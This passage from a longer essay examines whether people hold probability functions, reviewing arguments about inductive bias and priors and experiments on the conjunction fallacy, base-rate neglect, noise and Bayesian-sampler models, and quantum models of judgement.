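Here *bias* means the gap between the truth and the learner's average prediction over many possible data sets, and *variance* means how much the predictions vary around that average. Griffiths points out that bias in this sense depends on what the truth is. For example, a preference for straight lines produces no bias if the truth is a straight line.

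The same trade-off applies to estimating the bus's punctuality rate from three mornings. The table gives the estimate's average squared error (bias² plus variance) for two possible true rates.

| Learner | True rate 50% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the share of punctual mornings so far | 0.083 | 0.030 |
| Starts with Beta(1, 1) | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| Starts with Beta(10, 10) | 0.001 | 0.121 |

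The learner with the strong prior estimates the rate very accurately if the bus is on time half the time, and very poorly if it is nearly always on time. The learner who reports the share so far has no bias at either rate, but can only answer 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so chance has a large effect on the answer.

A prior can also make some hypotheses less plausible without ruling them out. Griffiths describes a learner that considers every eighth-degree curve but finds the more complicated ones less plausible before seeing any data. This learner makes sensible guesses from a few points and, unlike a learner that can fit only straight lines, can still learn a complicated curve if enough data support it.

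Priors matter most when data are scarce. Someone who has opened thousands of doors doesn't need a good prior to expect the next one to open. Step 2 is therefore strongest for new words, unfamiliar people and recent bus routes, and much weaker for the routine predictions that fill most of a day. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether learners' data are usually scarce. According to Griffiths, those who think people have strong subject-specific biases, as Noam Chomsky did for language, stress how little data learners get, while those who prefer a single flexible learning mechanism tend to play down the scarcity.

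### Wald's theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald supported the argument in a different way in the 1940s. A *decision rule* assigns an action to everything that a person might observe. One rule *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Wald's *complete class theorem* shows that, under certain conditions, every undominated rule is the best rule for a person with some prior, or a limit of such rules. The conditions hold, for instance, when there are finitely many states of the world, observations and actions.

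Suppose again that getting soaked is a loss of 5 and carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1. The sky is dark at breakfast on 80% of the days when it later rains and on 30% of the days when it stays dry. There are four rules for when to carry the umbrella that don't involve tossing a coin.

| Rule | Average cost on rainy days | Average cost on dry days | Prior probability of rain for which it is best |
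|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 1 | 1 | Above 47% |
| Carry if the sky is dark | 1.8 | 0.3 | 9% to 47% |
| Never carry | 5 | 0 | Below 9% |
| Carry if the sky is clear | 4.2 | 0.7 | None |

"Carry if the sky is dark" dominates "carry if the sky is clear", since it does better in either weather. None of the three remaining rules is dominated, and each is best for some range of priors. So people who avoid dominated rules act as if they had priors, even if they have never thought about probability.

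Like Savage's representation theorem, this is an as-if result. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the sky is dark acts as if their prior for rain were between 9% and 47%, but no quantity in their head has to lie in that range. The theorem also doesn't guarantee success, since never carrying an umbrella is an undominated rule but works badly in a city where it rains every other day.

The theorem does apply to consistency across decisions. Suppose someone never carries an umbrella, which fits a prior for rain below 9%, but also refuses to plan any picnic, which fits a prior above 50%. Each rule is undominated on its own. If both apply to the same days and their losses are added together, the pair is dominated, so some other way of making the two decisions would be better in any weather. But a person would have to consider all their decisions together to find that better way, and few people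 do.

Perfors cites a related claim from Bruno de Finetti, that in the long run a Bayesian reasoner will always out-predict a non-Bayesian one. This is little help to someone who has only a few observations, such as someone who has seen three buses. A Bayesian who gives the true hypothesis a prior of zero will also never come to believe it.

### Where the priors would come from

If people have priors that fit the world, something must have made them fit. In *Where do Bayesian priors come from?*, Suppes (2007) complains that Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage hardly discussed what did, and instead studied how to measure credences and whether they are coherent. An experienced physicist and a distinguished literature professor may both have perfectly coherent priors, but before a physics experiment we would much rather have the physicist's, because it comes from relevant experience.

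Suppes proposes that people build priors by association. When someone asks whether it will rain in London tomorrow morning, the words activate memories and patterns connected with rain, London and mornings, each weighted by past experience. The probability of rain is the total weight for rain divided by the combined weight for and against it. If the weights come to 7 for rain and 3 against, the probability is 70%.

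The forecaster's "70% rain" and "40% dry" could arise in this way if the question about dry weather activated different memories, with weights of 6 for rain and 4 against.

Weights can also represent how strong a prior is. Totals of 7 for rain and 3 for dry give the same 70% probability of rain as totals of 70 and 30. But if each new dry day adds 1 to the dry total, ten dry days reduce that probability to 35% with the smaller totals and only to 64% with the larger ones. Suppes assumes, however, that the influence of the past fades. If old weights lost a tenth of their value every day, the total could never exceed 10, and a lifetime of weather would count for no more than ten new days. He also assumes that the order of events has little effect on an association's strength, so people don't have to remember every shower.

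Experience in one case can supply the prior for another. Someone who has used twenty bus routes knows roughly how punctual buses are, and can apply that knowledge to the twenty-first. Griffiths describes models that learn about a particular bus and about buses in general at the same time. For him, the prior includes everything that makes a hypothesis plausible to a learner before they see the data, such as knowledge from other areas and the limits of working memory.

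Natural selection could supply biases that people couldn't learn in a single lifetime. Our ancestors had to survive only in the world they inhabited, so selection could favour a method that would fail in most imaginable histories. *Population codes of prior knowledge learned through environmental regularities* gives examples of biases that suit the actual world. Light almost always comes from above, and people interpret ambiguous shapes as if they were lit that way. Owls misjudge the direction of sounds far from where they are looking, an error that researchers have explained by a prior for directions near the centre of gaze. Neither example shows how much of the bias is inherited and how much is learned.

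Pruss (2014) argues that if God or natural selection has tuned our ordinary reasoning to a world like ours, we can model that reasoning with a set of priors that also suit the world. Our best guess at those priors may be much worse, so switching to explicit probabilities would discard information that the tuning had built into our reasoning. An AI builder who asks people for their priors may similarly get numbers that are less useful for predicting the world, and for predicting people, than those people's ordinary judgements are.

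Culture and circumstances also affect what people find plausible. The forum post *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction* suggests that people form categories for whatever they need to tell apart. A cook distinguishes boning knives from filleting knives, where other people see only kitchen knives. The post imagines a music fan who thinks people are generally nice but unreliable, and a prisoner who thinks betrayal is common but reputations can be trusted. Each would want the other's view if they changed places.

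The post compares these categories to a programming language. In *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction, hypotheses with shorter programs get higher priors. Similarly, a situation that a person can describe with a few familiar ideas seems more likely to them than one that needs many exceptions and caveats. People's built-in social concepts give them a bias that is useful for dealing with other people but misleading about lightning. Thor may seem to them a simpler explanation of thunder than Maxwell's equations, although the equations are mathematically far simpler.

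### From a useful bias to a prior

A living thing can have a bias that suits its environment without having credences. *Playing it safe* argues that living things with limited information should favour simpler models of their environment, and applies this to bacteria that usually grow freely but occasionally meet an antibiotic. The population benefits from keeping some slow-growing cells that would survive the drug. In wild *Escherichia coli*, between one and ten cells in a million are resistant. Bacteria have no degrees of confidence, even though one can describe keeping these cells as a bet on how often antibiotics appear.

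Perfors uses "prior" so broadly that any learner that generalises has one. In that sense step 5 does follow, but it adds almost nothing to step 3. Most people who say that humans have priors mean something more useful, a state that a person can combine with new evidence and new stakes.

We can test for such a state by changing the stakes. Suppose someone's prior for rain is 30%, and a dark sky raises their probability of rain to 53%. They take an umbrella, because carrying it is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. Someone else has only the rule "if the sky is dark, take it", and takes an umbrella on exactly the same days. Now suppose the only umbrella each of them has is so heavy that it is three times as much trouble to carry, which makes it worth carrying only if the chance of rain is above 60%. The person with the prior will leave it at home straight away, while the person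 with only the rule will carry it until they learn a new rule from experience.

Orlandi's *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* raises a similar doubt about vision. The priors described by Bayesian models may just be biases in how the visual system processes its input. The system needn't represent probabilities or draw inferences from them.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that simple heuristics often serve people better than elaborate calculation. You can use one of them, *take-the-best*, to guess which of two cities is larger. You check the most reliable clue first, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. If only one city has a team, you choose that city and ignore the other clues. Otherwise, you go on to the next clue. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested this on a range of real data sets, it often predicted new cases as well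 as, and sometimes better than, multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues.

The bias-variance trade-off explains how this is possible. Ignoring clues increases the bias but reduces the variance, because there are fewer weights to estimate from a small sample. So the formal result that seemed to support priors supports heuristics just as well. A defender of priors can correctly answer that the person must already know which clues are reliable, and that this is knowledge about what to expect. But a ranking of clues contains much less information than a probability function. It doesn't include the probability that the chosen city is larger, or how much evidence it would take to change the answer.

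Natural selection also doesn't guarantee accurate priors, because it acts on what animals do, not on what they believe. Suppose 5% of rustles in the grass are snakes, and being bitten harms a mouse 50 times as much as running away. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a snake exceeds 2%. A mouse that gives each rustle a 5% chance of being a snake, and weighs the harms correctly, will run every time. So will a mouse that thinks every rustle is a snake. They survive equally often, although the second is wrong about almost every rustle. Similarly, people who avoided marshes because they blamed fever on foul air were protected from malaria without understanding its cause.

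### What it means for a prior to fit the world

Many researchers take step 4 to mean that priors should match how often things happen. *Population codes of prior knowledge learned through environmental regularities* says that prior knowledge should somehow match the statistics of the environment for inference to be optimal. Feldman (2013), in *Tuning Your Priors to the World*, objects that Bayesian theory doesn't require this. Bayesians traditionally regard a probability as a degree of belief, not a frequency in the world that the mind could copy.

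Feldman also argues that copying observed frequencies makes for bad predictions, because those frequencies are partly due to chance. He says that whenever people are uncertain about their environment, their priors should be simpler and more evenly spread than the frequencies they have seen. If the bus has been on time for three mornings, the observed frequency is 100%, but hardly anyone should be that confident about the fourth. Averaged over all possible punctuality rates, a learner who reports the observed frequency after three mornings has a squared error of 0.056, compared with 0.033 for a learner who starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior. Reporting the observed frequency does slightly better if the true rate is 90%, but the learner can't know the true rate after only three mornings.

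*What Are the “True” Statistics of the Environment?* (2017) argues that even if true probabilities exist, there is no objective way to tell what they are, because observers with different information will arrive at different estimates and no general procedure can determine which is right. For example, the frequency of rain over all days differs from its frequency in October, which differs from its frequency on October mornings with a dark sky.

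These objections change step 4 but don't refute it. A bias has to lead to good enough predictions and decisions in the situations a person meets, and a prior designed to differ from past frequencies may do this better than one that copies them. A gap between people's priors and recorded frequencies is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

### Whether anyone could do the calculations

Even a perfect prior is useless if nobody can calculate with it. Bayesian networks are a standard way to store a large probability function compactly, by recording only which things directly affect which others. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in such a network is *NP-hard*, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless P equals NP, which almost no expert believes. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the answers to a guaranteed accuracy is also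 NP-hard.

Sampling shows why approximation may not help. Suppose someone imagines situations at random and keeps those that match what they have seen. If they have noticed ten features, each present half the time independently of the others, only about one imagined situation in 1,024 will match. Each further such feature doubles the number of situations they must imagine, on average, to find a match. Cleverer sampling methods exist, but Dagum and Luby's result implies that none is fast for every network.

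Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that researchers can't defend a Bayesian model of the mind just by calling it approximate. They said researchers have to state what restricts the problems people face and show that inference is feasible under those restrictions.

The usual reply is that everyday problems have structure that makes them easier. Suppose each day's weather depends only on the previous day's, and someone wants the probability of rain in 40 days. Adding up the probabilities of all the possible sequences of wet and dry days would be impractical, because there are more than a trillion of them. But we can work out the probabilities for tomorrow, use them to work out the next day's, and continue. This takes four multiplications a day, or 160 in all. Many problems are like this, because most things directly affect only a few others.

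This is a good reply for problems that have such structure, but not every problem a person might think about has it. The reply also requires a different kind of structure from the kind that makes the no-free-lunch theorems inapplicable. The laws that govern a situation may be simple enough to learn from a few examples and still have consequences that nobody can work out. Perfors accepts that checking every hypothesis is infeasible in all but the simplest models, and notes that in practice Bayesian models search through only some hypotheses. The hardness results don't favour heuristics either, because no rule of thumb can reliably and quickly solve a problem for which no fast method exists, though one may do well on the cases people meet.

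### The weaker conclusion

The argument shows that people have inductive biases that suit the situations they usually face well enough for them to act successfully. A modeller can often describe such a bias, for a given kind of task, with a prior. But it doesn't follow that the person holds that prior as a separate state, or that the priors for different tasks belong to a single probability function.

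According to Rescorla, Bayesian models in cognitive science describe certain mental processes as conforming, at least approximately, to Bayesian norms. This is compatible with a mind that reasons in a Bayesian way about some things and uses rules of thumb for others.

A builder still needs to include some human biases, because a system that starts with Beta(10, 10) will disagree with people who start with Beta(1, 1), even after both see the same three buses. But the builder could supply the bias as an explicit prior, as a set of heuristics, or through training on enough human judgements, and the necessity argument gives no reason to prefer any one of these.

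## Experiments on the probabilities people state

The simplest way to look for a probability function is to ask people how likely things are and check their answers against the rules of probability. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran many such experiments in the 1970s and 1980s. They found large errors, which most people made in the same direction, and many psychologists concluded that people don't reason with probabilities at all. Other researchers have since shown that someone with a coherent probability function could make some of these errors if their memory is noisy or if they consider only a few examples before answering.

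### Two famous errors

Tversky and Kahneman published their best-known experiment in 1983. They told people about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear protests as a student, and asked them to rank several statements about her by probability. One was that Linda is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement can't be more probable than the first.

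According to *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2014), Tversky and Kahneman first gave the two statements to separate groups, and the longer statement got the higher average rank. They then gave both statements to the same people, expecting them to notice the problem, but in some versions more than 80% still ranked the longer statement higher. Psychologists call this the *conjunction fallacy*.

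The other famous error is base-rate neglect, which the medical test illustrated. In a 1973 experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told one group that a set of short descriptions covered 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the reverse. Both groups read the same five descriptions and gave the probability that each person was an engineer. The average answer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. By Bayes' rule, a description that warrants 50% in the first group warrants 84% in the second. One description fitted engineers and lawyers equally well, and both groups answered about 50%, although the right answers were 30% and 70%. People given no description used the proportions correctly.

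Experts make this error too. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School how likely a person who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The correct answer is about 2%. The most common answer was 95%, and only 11 of the 60 answered correctly.

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people making such judgements "do not appear to follow the calculus of chance". They proposed that people rely on heuristics, such as judging probability by how closely a case resembles a category. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. Similarly, how closely a person resembles an engineer does not depend on how many engineers there are. If people answer this way, we have no reason to expect their answers to come from a probability function.

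Some critics thought people had misunderstood the question about Linda, perhaps by taking "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". Experimenters tested this by offering that reading as a third option, or by having people bet on the statements without mentioning probability. According to Costello and Watts, the fallacy rate fell to between 10% and 50% in these experiments. Asking how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers typically reduced the rate to between 20% and 40%. Counts also help people use base rates. In 1995 Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people solved 16% of problems like the medical test when the problems gave probabilities, and 46% when they gave counts of people.

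Resemblance doesn't explain every conjunction fallacy either. People also commit the fallacy when they judge imaginary aliens, for whom they have no typical member in mind, and when they judge claims about two unrelated people, such as that Bob is a bank teller and Linda is a feminist.

### How noise could produce errors

Costello and Watts propose that people estimate a probability by counting remembered examples. To judge how often it is windy, someone goes through remembered days and counts the windy ones. Each time they check a day, they have a small chance d of misreading it, taking a windy day for a calm one or the reverse.

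If the true share of windy days in memory is p, the person correctly counts a proportion 1 − d of the windy days and wrongly counts a proportion d of the calm ones. The average estimate is therefore:

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

With d = 0.25, a probability of 10% becomes 30% on average, 90% becomes 70%, and 50% stays the same. So random mistakes shift the average answer towards 50%. People's answers show this pattern, which psychologists call *conservatism*.

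The same formula explains why people's estimates for the parts of an event often add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6, made up of 0.3 for light rain, 0.2 for moderate rain and 0.1 for heavy rain. With d = 0.25, the average estimates for the three parts are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, which add up to 1.05, while the average estimate for rain is only 0.55. The excess is d for each part after the first. But the average estimates for "rain" and "dry" add up to exactly 1, because noise raises one by as much as it lowers the other. Experiments have found both patterns. On this account, the forecaster who said "70% rain" and "40% dry" would give pairs that add up to 90% about as often as pairs that add up to 110%.

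Noise can also produce conjunction fallacies. If "A" has a probability of 0.20 and "A and B" has a probability of 0.15, the average estimates are 0.35 and 0.325, which are so close that random variation will often reverse them. But it can't reverse them more than half the time if estimates of "A and B" are no noisier than estimates of "A". Costello and Watts think the rates above 80% in the Linda problem come from other features of the task. In a later version of the model, they allow extra noise for questions with "and" or "or", which removes the limit.

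Many theories predict conservatism, so these explanations would be unremarkable on their own. But Costello and Watts also devised a clever test in which the noise should cancel out. For any coherent probability function, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. When we replace each probability with its noisy average, two terms add d and two subtract it, so the total is still zero. P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) is also zero for a coherent function, but with noise two terms add d and only one subtracts it, so the total should be d.

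For example, suppose that rain has a probability of 0.6, wind 0.5, both 0.4 and at least one 0.7. With d = 0.25, the average estimates are 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.60, and 0.55 + 0.50 − 0.45 − 0.60 = 0. Wind without rain has a probability of 0.1 and an average estimate of 0.30, and 0.55 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0.25.

In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of Irish weather types, such as "cloudy" and "cold", on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, Costello and Watts analysed answers from 66 students about nine pairs. People committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases in the first experiment and 46% in the second. The table shows the results for the combined answers.

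| Combination of answers | Prediction | Average result, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 | 0.7 in the first experiment, −3.9 in the second |
| P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 | 3.8 |
| Four combinations with one d left over | d | 22.5 to 26.5 |
| Two combinations with two d's left over | 2d | 48.7 and 52.7 |

The model fits the last two rows very well with d at about 0.25. It fits the first two rows less well in the second experiment. Costello and Watts average the −3.9 and 3.8 to get −0.01, but these deviations are in opposite directions, and each is more than three standard errors from zero if we treat the answers as independent. Extra noise for "and" and "or" could explain the −3.9. If the extra noise is e, the model predicts −2e × (1 − P(A) − P(B)), which is −4 points when e is 0.1 and the two probabilities add up to 0.8.

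Costello and Watts argue that no heuristic could make the errors cancel in this way unless it followed the rules of probability. That seems too strong, because averaging can also make them cancel. Suppose someone answers both "rain and wind" and "rain or wind" with the average of their separate answers for rain and wind. The two averages add up to the sum of the separate answers, so the first combination is exactly zero. If they also average for "rain and not wind", the combinations in the third row all come to 50 points and those in the fourth row to 100. Someone who averaged on half of the questions and answered coherently on the rest would produce 0, 25 and 50, which is close to what Costello and Watts found. Averaging can't fully explain people's answers, because it makes "A and B" more probable than its less probable part every time, but the cancellation doesn't show that noise is the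 cause.

Costello and Watts also estimated d for each student and found that students with a higher d committed more conjunction fallacies, with a correlation of 0.57. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they calculated d partly from the answers to "A and B", so anyone who gives high answers to those questions will tend to have a high d and commit many fallacies.

### The Bayesian sampler

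Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater offered a different explanation in *The Bayesian Sampler* in 2020. The paper describes someone at a village fair who wonders how likely they are to knock a coconut off its stand. The person remembers or imagines a few throws. If they imagine just one and it succeeds, the proportion of successes is 100%, but it would be rash to give that as the probability, so a sensible person would give a lower number.

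In their model, people hedge by starting with a symmetric prior, Beta(b, b), for what the probability might be. They then learn from imagined throws by the same rule as the Bayesian learners who waited for the bus. After S hits in N samples, this gives:

estimate = (S + b) / (N + 2b)

With b = 1 and one successful throw, the estimate is 2/3. If the internal model gives the event probability p, there are Np hits on average, so the average estimate is (Np + b)/(N + 2b). This is the noise model's formula with d = b/(N + 2b). The two theories predict the same average answers to questions about single events and events joined by "and" or "or", although the noise model explains the pull towards the middle as the result of mistakes and the other theory explains it as reasonable inference.

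The conjunction fallacy follows if people draw fewer samples for "A and B" than for A, perhaps because checking both takes more effort. Suppose that P(A) = 0.20, P(A and B) = 0.15 and b = 1. With eight samples for each question, the average estimates are 2.6/10 = 0.26 for A and 2.2/10 = 0.22 for "A and B", which are in the right order. With only three samples for "A and B", its average estimate rises to 1.45/5 = 0.29, so the person tends to commit the fallacy even though their internal model is coherent.

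The model predicts the reverse for likely events. If P(A) = 0.80 and P(A and B) = 0.75, eight samples for the first and three for the second give average estimates of 0.74 and 0.65. Using fewer samples pulls the second estimate further down towards 0.5, which makes the conjunction fallacy rarer.

Hedging makes people's answers more accurate but less coherent. Before drawing any samples, a person would answer 50% to "rain and wind", 50% to "rain and no wind", and 50% to "rain", although the first two should add up to the third. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater acknowledge that using one generic prior for every question causes this inconsistency. They suggest that people use it because it is simple and because everyday questions are often ambiguous. A coherent alternative exists, but with equal numbers of samples for each question it would make people's average answers coherent, which they are not.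 So even if the internal model is a coherent probability function, the prior that shapes the answers is not part of it.

The two theories make different predictions about conditional probabilities. Suppose it is icy on 10% of days, frosty on 10%, and both on 9%, so that 90% of frosty days are icy. To judge how likely ice is on a frosty day, the noisy rememberer looks for frosty days among all remembered days. If d = 0.1 and they remember 100 days, they pick out nine of the ten frosty days and wrongly pick out nine others. On average they count 8.36 of these 18 days as icy, so they answer 46%. The Bayesian sampler imagines only frosty days and hedges, which gives 82% for the same d.

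Zhu, Sanborn and Chater tested this by asking 59 people about English weather, using pairs of words with similar meanings, such as "icy" and "frosty". Eight combinations of the answers should equal zero under the noise model but not under their own model. Seven differed from zero in the direction they predicted. Their model also best fit the average answers of 40 of the 59 people, compared with 18 for the noise model. In a second experiment, which used less closely related kinds of weather, their model fit best for 52 of 84 people.

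The individual answers gave less clear evidence. When Zhu, Sanborn and Chater assumed that people draw at most 17 samples, their model fitted better than the noise model. When they allowed larger samples, their model no longer fitted better in the first experiment, and the noise model fitted better in the second. They also point out that a noise model in which people imagine only the frosty days would predict the same averages as their model.

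### What the variation in answers adds

Since the averages can't settle the matter, Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, measured how much a person's answers vary when asked the same question again. In Costello and Watts's original version, people go through every remembered day, so only the misreadings vary, and the variance is the same for every question. But people's answers vary most when they are near 50% and least when they are near 0% or 100%, as we would expect if people draw a new sample each time.

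Sundh and colleagues therefore compared versions of both theories in which people draw N samples. If m is the average answer to a question, the predictions are:

- noise model: variance = m(1 − m)/N
- Bayesian sampler: variance = [m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)]/N

The two theories predict different amounts of variation in people's answers about an event that never happens in their internal model. Someone with a noisy memory sometimes misreads a sample, so their answers vary around a number above zero. A Bayesian sampler with N = 3 and b = 1 never finds a hit, so they always answer 20%.

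Sundh and colleagues analysed four experiments in which people answered each question three times. One covered single future events, such as an early British general election, and the others covered the weather. All four showed the lower variance that the Bayesian sampler predicts. People seemed to draw very few samples, between about 2.7 and 6.7 on average. The estimates of b were between 0.24 and 0.35, which implies a prior that favours probabilities near 0 and 1. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater had found a similar value, 0.27, by fitting a prior to data that Stewart and colleagues published in 2006 on how often expressions such as "likely" and "doubtful" occur in British English and what probabilities people think they express.

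This is the best evidence that people adjust their answers after sampling, but it is evidence about groups. Only 76 of the 323 participants showed a statistically significant effect individually, as Sundh and colleagues expected with so few repetitions. They also didn't register their analysis in advance.

The size of the adjustment is also a problem. In these experiments d was between 0.04 and 0.08, while Costello and Watts's Irish students needed a d of about 0.25. With three samples, a prior would need a b of 1.5 to produce that much conservatism, about five times the values Sundh and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the participants and questions differed, but it suggests that hedging accounts for only part of the pull towards the middle. Sundh and colleagues accept that noise in memory could also contribute.

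### Samples that depend on one another

The original Bayesian sampler draws each example independently, but people's thoughts tend to follow on from one another. Someone naming animals may list several pets before moving on to farm animals. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) replaces the independent examples with a chain in which each is similar to the one before. Statisticians often use such chains to sample from distributions that are too complicated to calculate exactly. With the paper's settings, about 30 linked examples contain as much information as five independent ones.

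If a chain is short, its starting point affects the answer. This explains an effect of wording. People give a higher probability to "death from heart attack, cancer or another natural cause" than to "death from a natural cause", although the two mean the same. If the examples are unusual causes of death, people give a lower probability than they do for the plain wording. On the chain model, the examples set the starting point, and natural deaths are easier to imagine starting from common examples than from rare ones.

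Zhu and colleagues also let the prior depend on how many options people have in mind. Suppose someone's internal model gives Sunday a 1/7 chance of being the hottest day of the week, they draw five samples, and the prior adds a pseudo-count of 1 for each option. If they think of the options as "Sunday" and "not Sunday", their average answer is (5/7 + 1)/(5 + 2), or about 24%. If they think of seven days, it is (5/7 + 1)/(5 + 7), or about 14%. People's answers do move towards an even split among whichever options they consider.

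The model applies the same process to choices, confidence and response times, and reproduces the direction of more than 20 known effects. This breadth makes it more credible than a theory designed only for the Linda problem. However, Zhu and colleagues aimed to reproduce general patterns, which a model can do without predicting the size of each effect.

In *Noise in Cognition* (2025), Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues argue that most of the variation in people's judgements may arise during thinking rather than in sensing or responding. They also say that most changes from one answer to the next are small but a few are very large, and that each answer is related to many earlier ones. Adding independent, bell-shaped noise to a model's answers would therefore give them roughly the right spread but the wrong pattern over time.

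### Errors that a pull towards the middle can't explain

Base-rate neglect is a serious problem for all these models. A pull towards 50% can raise a 2% chance to 20% or 30%, but not past 50%, and the most common answer at Harvard was 95%. Costello and Watts list base-rate neglect among the biases their model doesn't address. A defender of sampling could say that the doctors imagined ill people testing positive, when they should have imagined people who had tested positive and asked how many were ill. That may be right, but then the error comes from sampling the wrong thing, and drawing more samples wouldn't correct it.

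The same can happen with conjunctions. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and how many would have "n" as the sixth letter. People gave higher numbers for "ing" because those words are easier to think of, even though every one of them has "n" as its sixth letter. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater count this as support for sampling, but samples that come to mind so unevenly don't reflect a single coherent function.

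Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, argue that noise doesn't explain the conjunction fallacy, even where Costello and Watts apply it. They think the fallacy depends on *inductive confirmation*, how much the evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis. For example, the description of Linda greatly raises the probability that she is a feminist.

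In a 2013 paper with Selena Russo, they tested this by describing a person with a degree in violin performance. People judged whether this person was an expert mountaineer, an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Nearly everyone owns an umbrella, but a violin degree is hardly evidence of owning one. Those who committed the fallacy mostly preferred the mountaineer who gives music lessons. The models predict a preference for the umbrella, because if both conjunctions are pulled towards the middle in the same way, the more probable one should still get the higher average answer.

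Zhu, Sanborn and Chater reply that in other experiments the fallacy was less common when confirmation was higher. But they accept that their basic model can't produce one pattern that supports Crupi and Tentori, in which people sometimes judge B less likely than C given A, yet judge "A and B" more likely than "A and C". Costello and Watts say their model can match this with suitable settings. A sampler could also match it if a violin degree brings music lessons to mind more easily than umbrellas, but the answers would again depend on what comes to mind.

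Crupi and Tentori also argue that even if noise did explain the fallacy, people's judgements would still be systematically biased. In their view, an error isn't rational just because a coherent process produces it.

### Quantum models

Another group of psychologists thinks that people follow rules of probability that differ from the standard ones. Their models borrow the mathematics of quantum theory, without assuming that the brain works by quantum physics. They represent a person's state of mind as an arrow of length 1, and each answer to a question as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that answer's direction. When the person gives an answer, the arrow turns to point in that answer's direction.

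Suppose the arrow for Linda is 15 degrees from "feminist" and 75 degrees from "bank teller", and the two directions are 60 degrees apart. The probability of "feminist" is then 93% and that of "bank teller" is 7%. If someone considers "feminist" first and accepts it, the arrow turns to that direction, and the probability of "bank teller" becomes 25%. The probability of accepting both is 0.93 × 0.25, or 23%, more than three times the 7% for "bank teller" alone. Thinking of Linda as a feminist has made it easier to see her as a bank teller. If they consider "bank teller" first, the probability of accepting both is under 2%.

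These models therefore predict that the order of questions matters, and it often does. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of Americans said that Bill Clinton was honest when the question came first, and 57% said so when it followed the same question about Al Gore. The models also predict that the chance of someone giving the same answer to both questions, whether yes or no, is exactly the same in either order. In the example with Linda it is 25% both ways, because it depends only on the angle between the two directions. In 2014 Zheng Wang, Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues reported that this prediction held closely across 70 American surveys.

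If quantum models are right, a person has an ordinary probability function for any set of questions they can consider together, but no single function covers all their questions. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater cite comparisons in which the noise model predicted several combinations of answers better than a quantum model did. Their own basic model predicts no order effects, although they think reusing samples from one question to the next could produce them.

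The two approaches have since moved closer together. Jiaqi Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues developed the *Quantum Sequential Sampler*, in which quantum rules determine the underlying probabilities and a step-by-step sampling process turns them into answers. They compared it with the Bayesian sampler in a large new experiment and argued that theirs was the better account. They also found that people systematically overestimated probabilities. The Bayesian sampler's symmetric prior can't explain a general overestimate, because if it raises the average answer for "rain", it lowers the average answer for "dry" by the same amount. An asymmetric prior could, but it would need independent justification.

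### Treating what is likely as certain

Samuel Johnson, Thomas Merchant and Frank Keil question the assumption behind noise and sampling models that people use their degrees of confidence when they reason further. In eight studies published in 2020, they gave people two possible explanations of some facts, one more plausible than the other. People agreed that the less plausible explanation might be true, but they ignored it when they used the explanations to predict something else. The researchers call this *belief digitization*, because people treat uncertain information as either true or false.

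For example, suppose the forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, and the bus is late on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. The chance of a late bus is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. Someone who digitizes assumes that it will rain and answers 80%. If the chance of rain rises to 90%, the right answer rises to 74%, but their answer is still 80%.

Drawing a single sample doesn't explain this. If each person imagined one day, 70% of them would imagine rain and answer 80%, and the others would answer 20%, so the average would still be 62%. If each person instead imagined five days and assumed whichever weather was more common, about 84% of them would assume rain, and the average answer would be about 70%. So a mind that samples could come close to digitizing if it settled each question by the majority of a few samples before going on to the next.

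Johnson, Merchant and Keil suggest that people digitize because it is hard to imagine the consequences of several possibilities at once. Their results fit Norby's example of Lot, who admits that he might win the lottery but plans as if he won't. The participants did acknowledge the less plausible explanation, so the results don't show that people lack credences. But a probability function that doesn't influence the next inference does much less than Bayesian theories usually assume.

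### What stated probabilities can reveal

The weather experiments support the idea that people's answers on a given topic have a common source. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater asked 20 different questions about each pair of weather words, and their model derived all the average answers from three underlying probabilities plus a few settings for sampling and hedging. If the answers had come from unrelated cues, three probabilities would probably not have been enough. But the researchers assumed that these probabilities were coherent and fitted them to the answers. They also modelled one pair of words at a time, so their results don't show that a person's judgements about frost, elections and buses all belong to one function.

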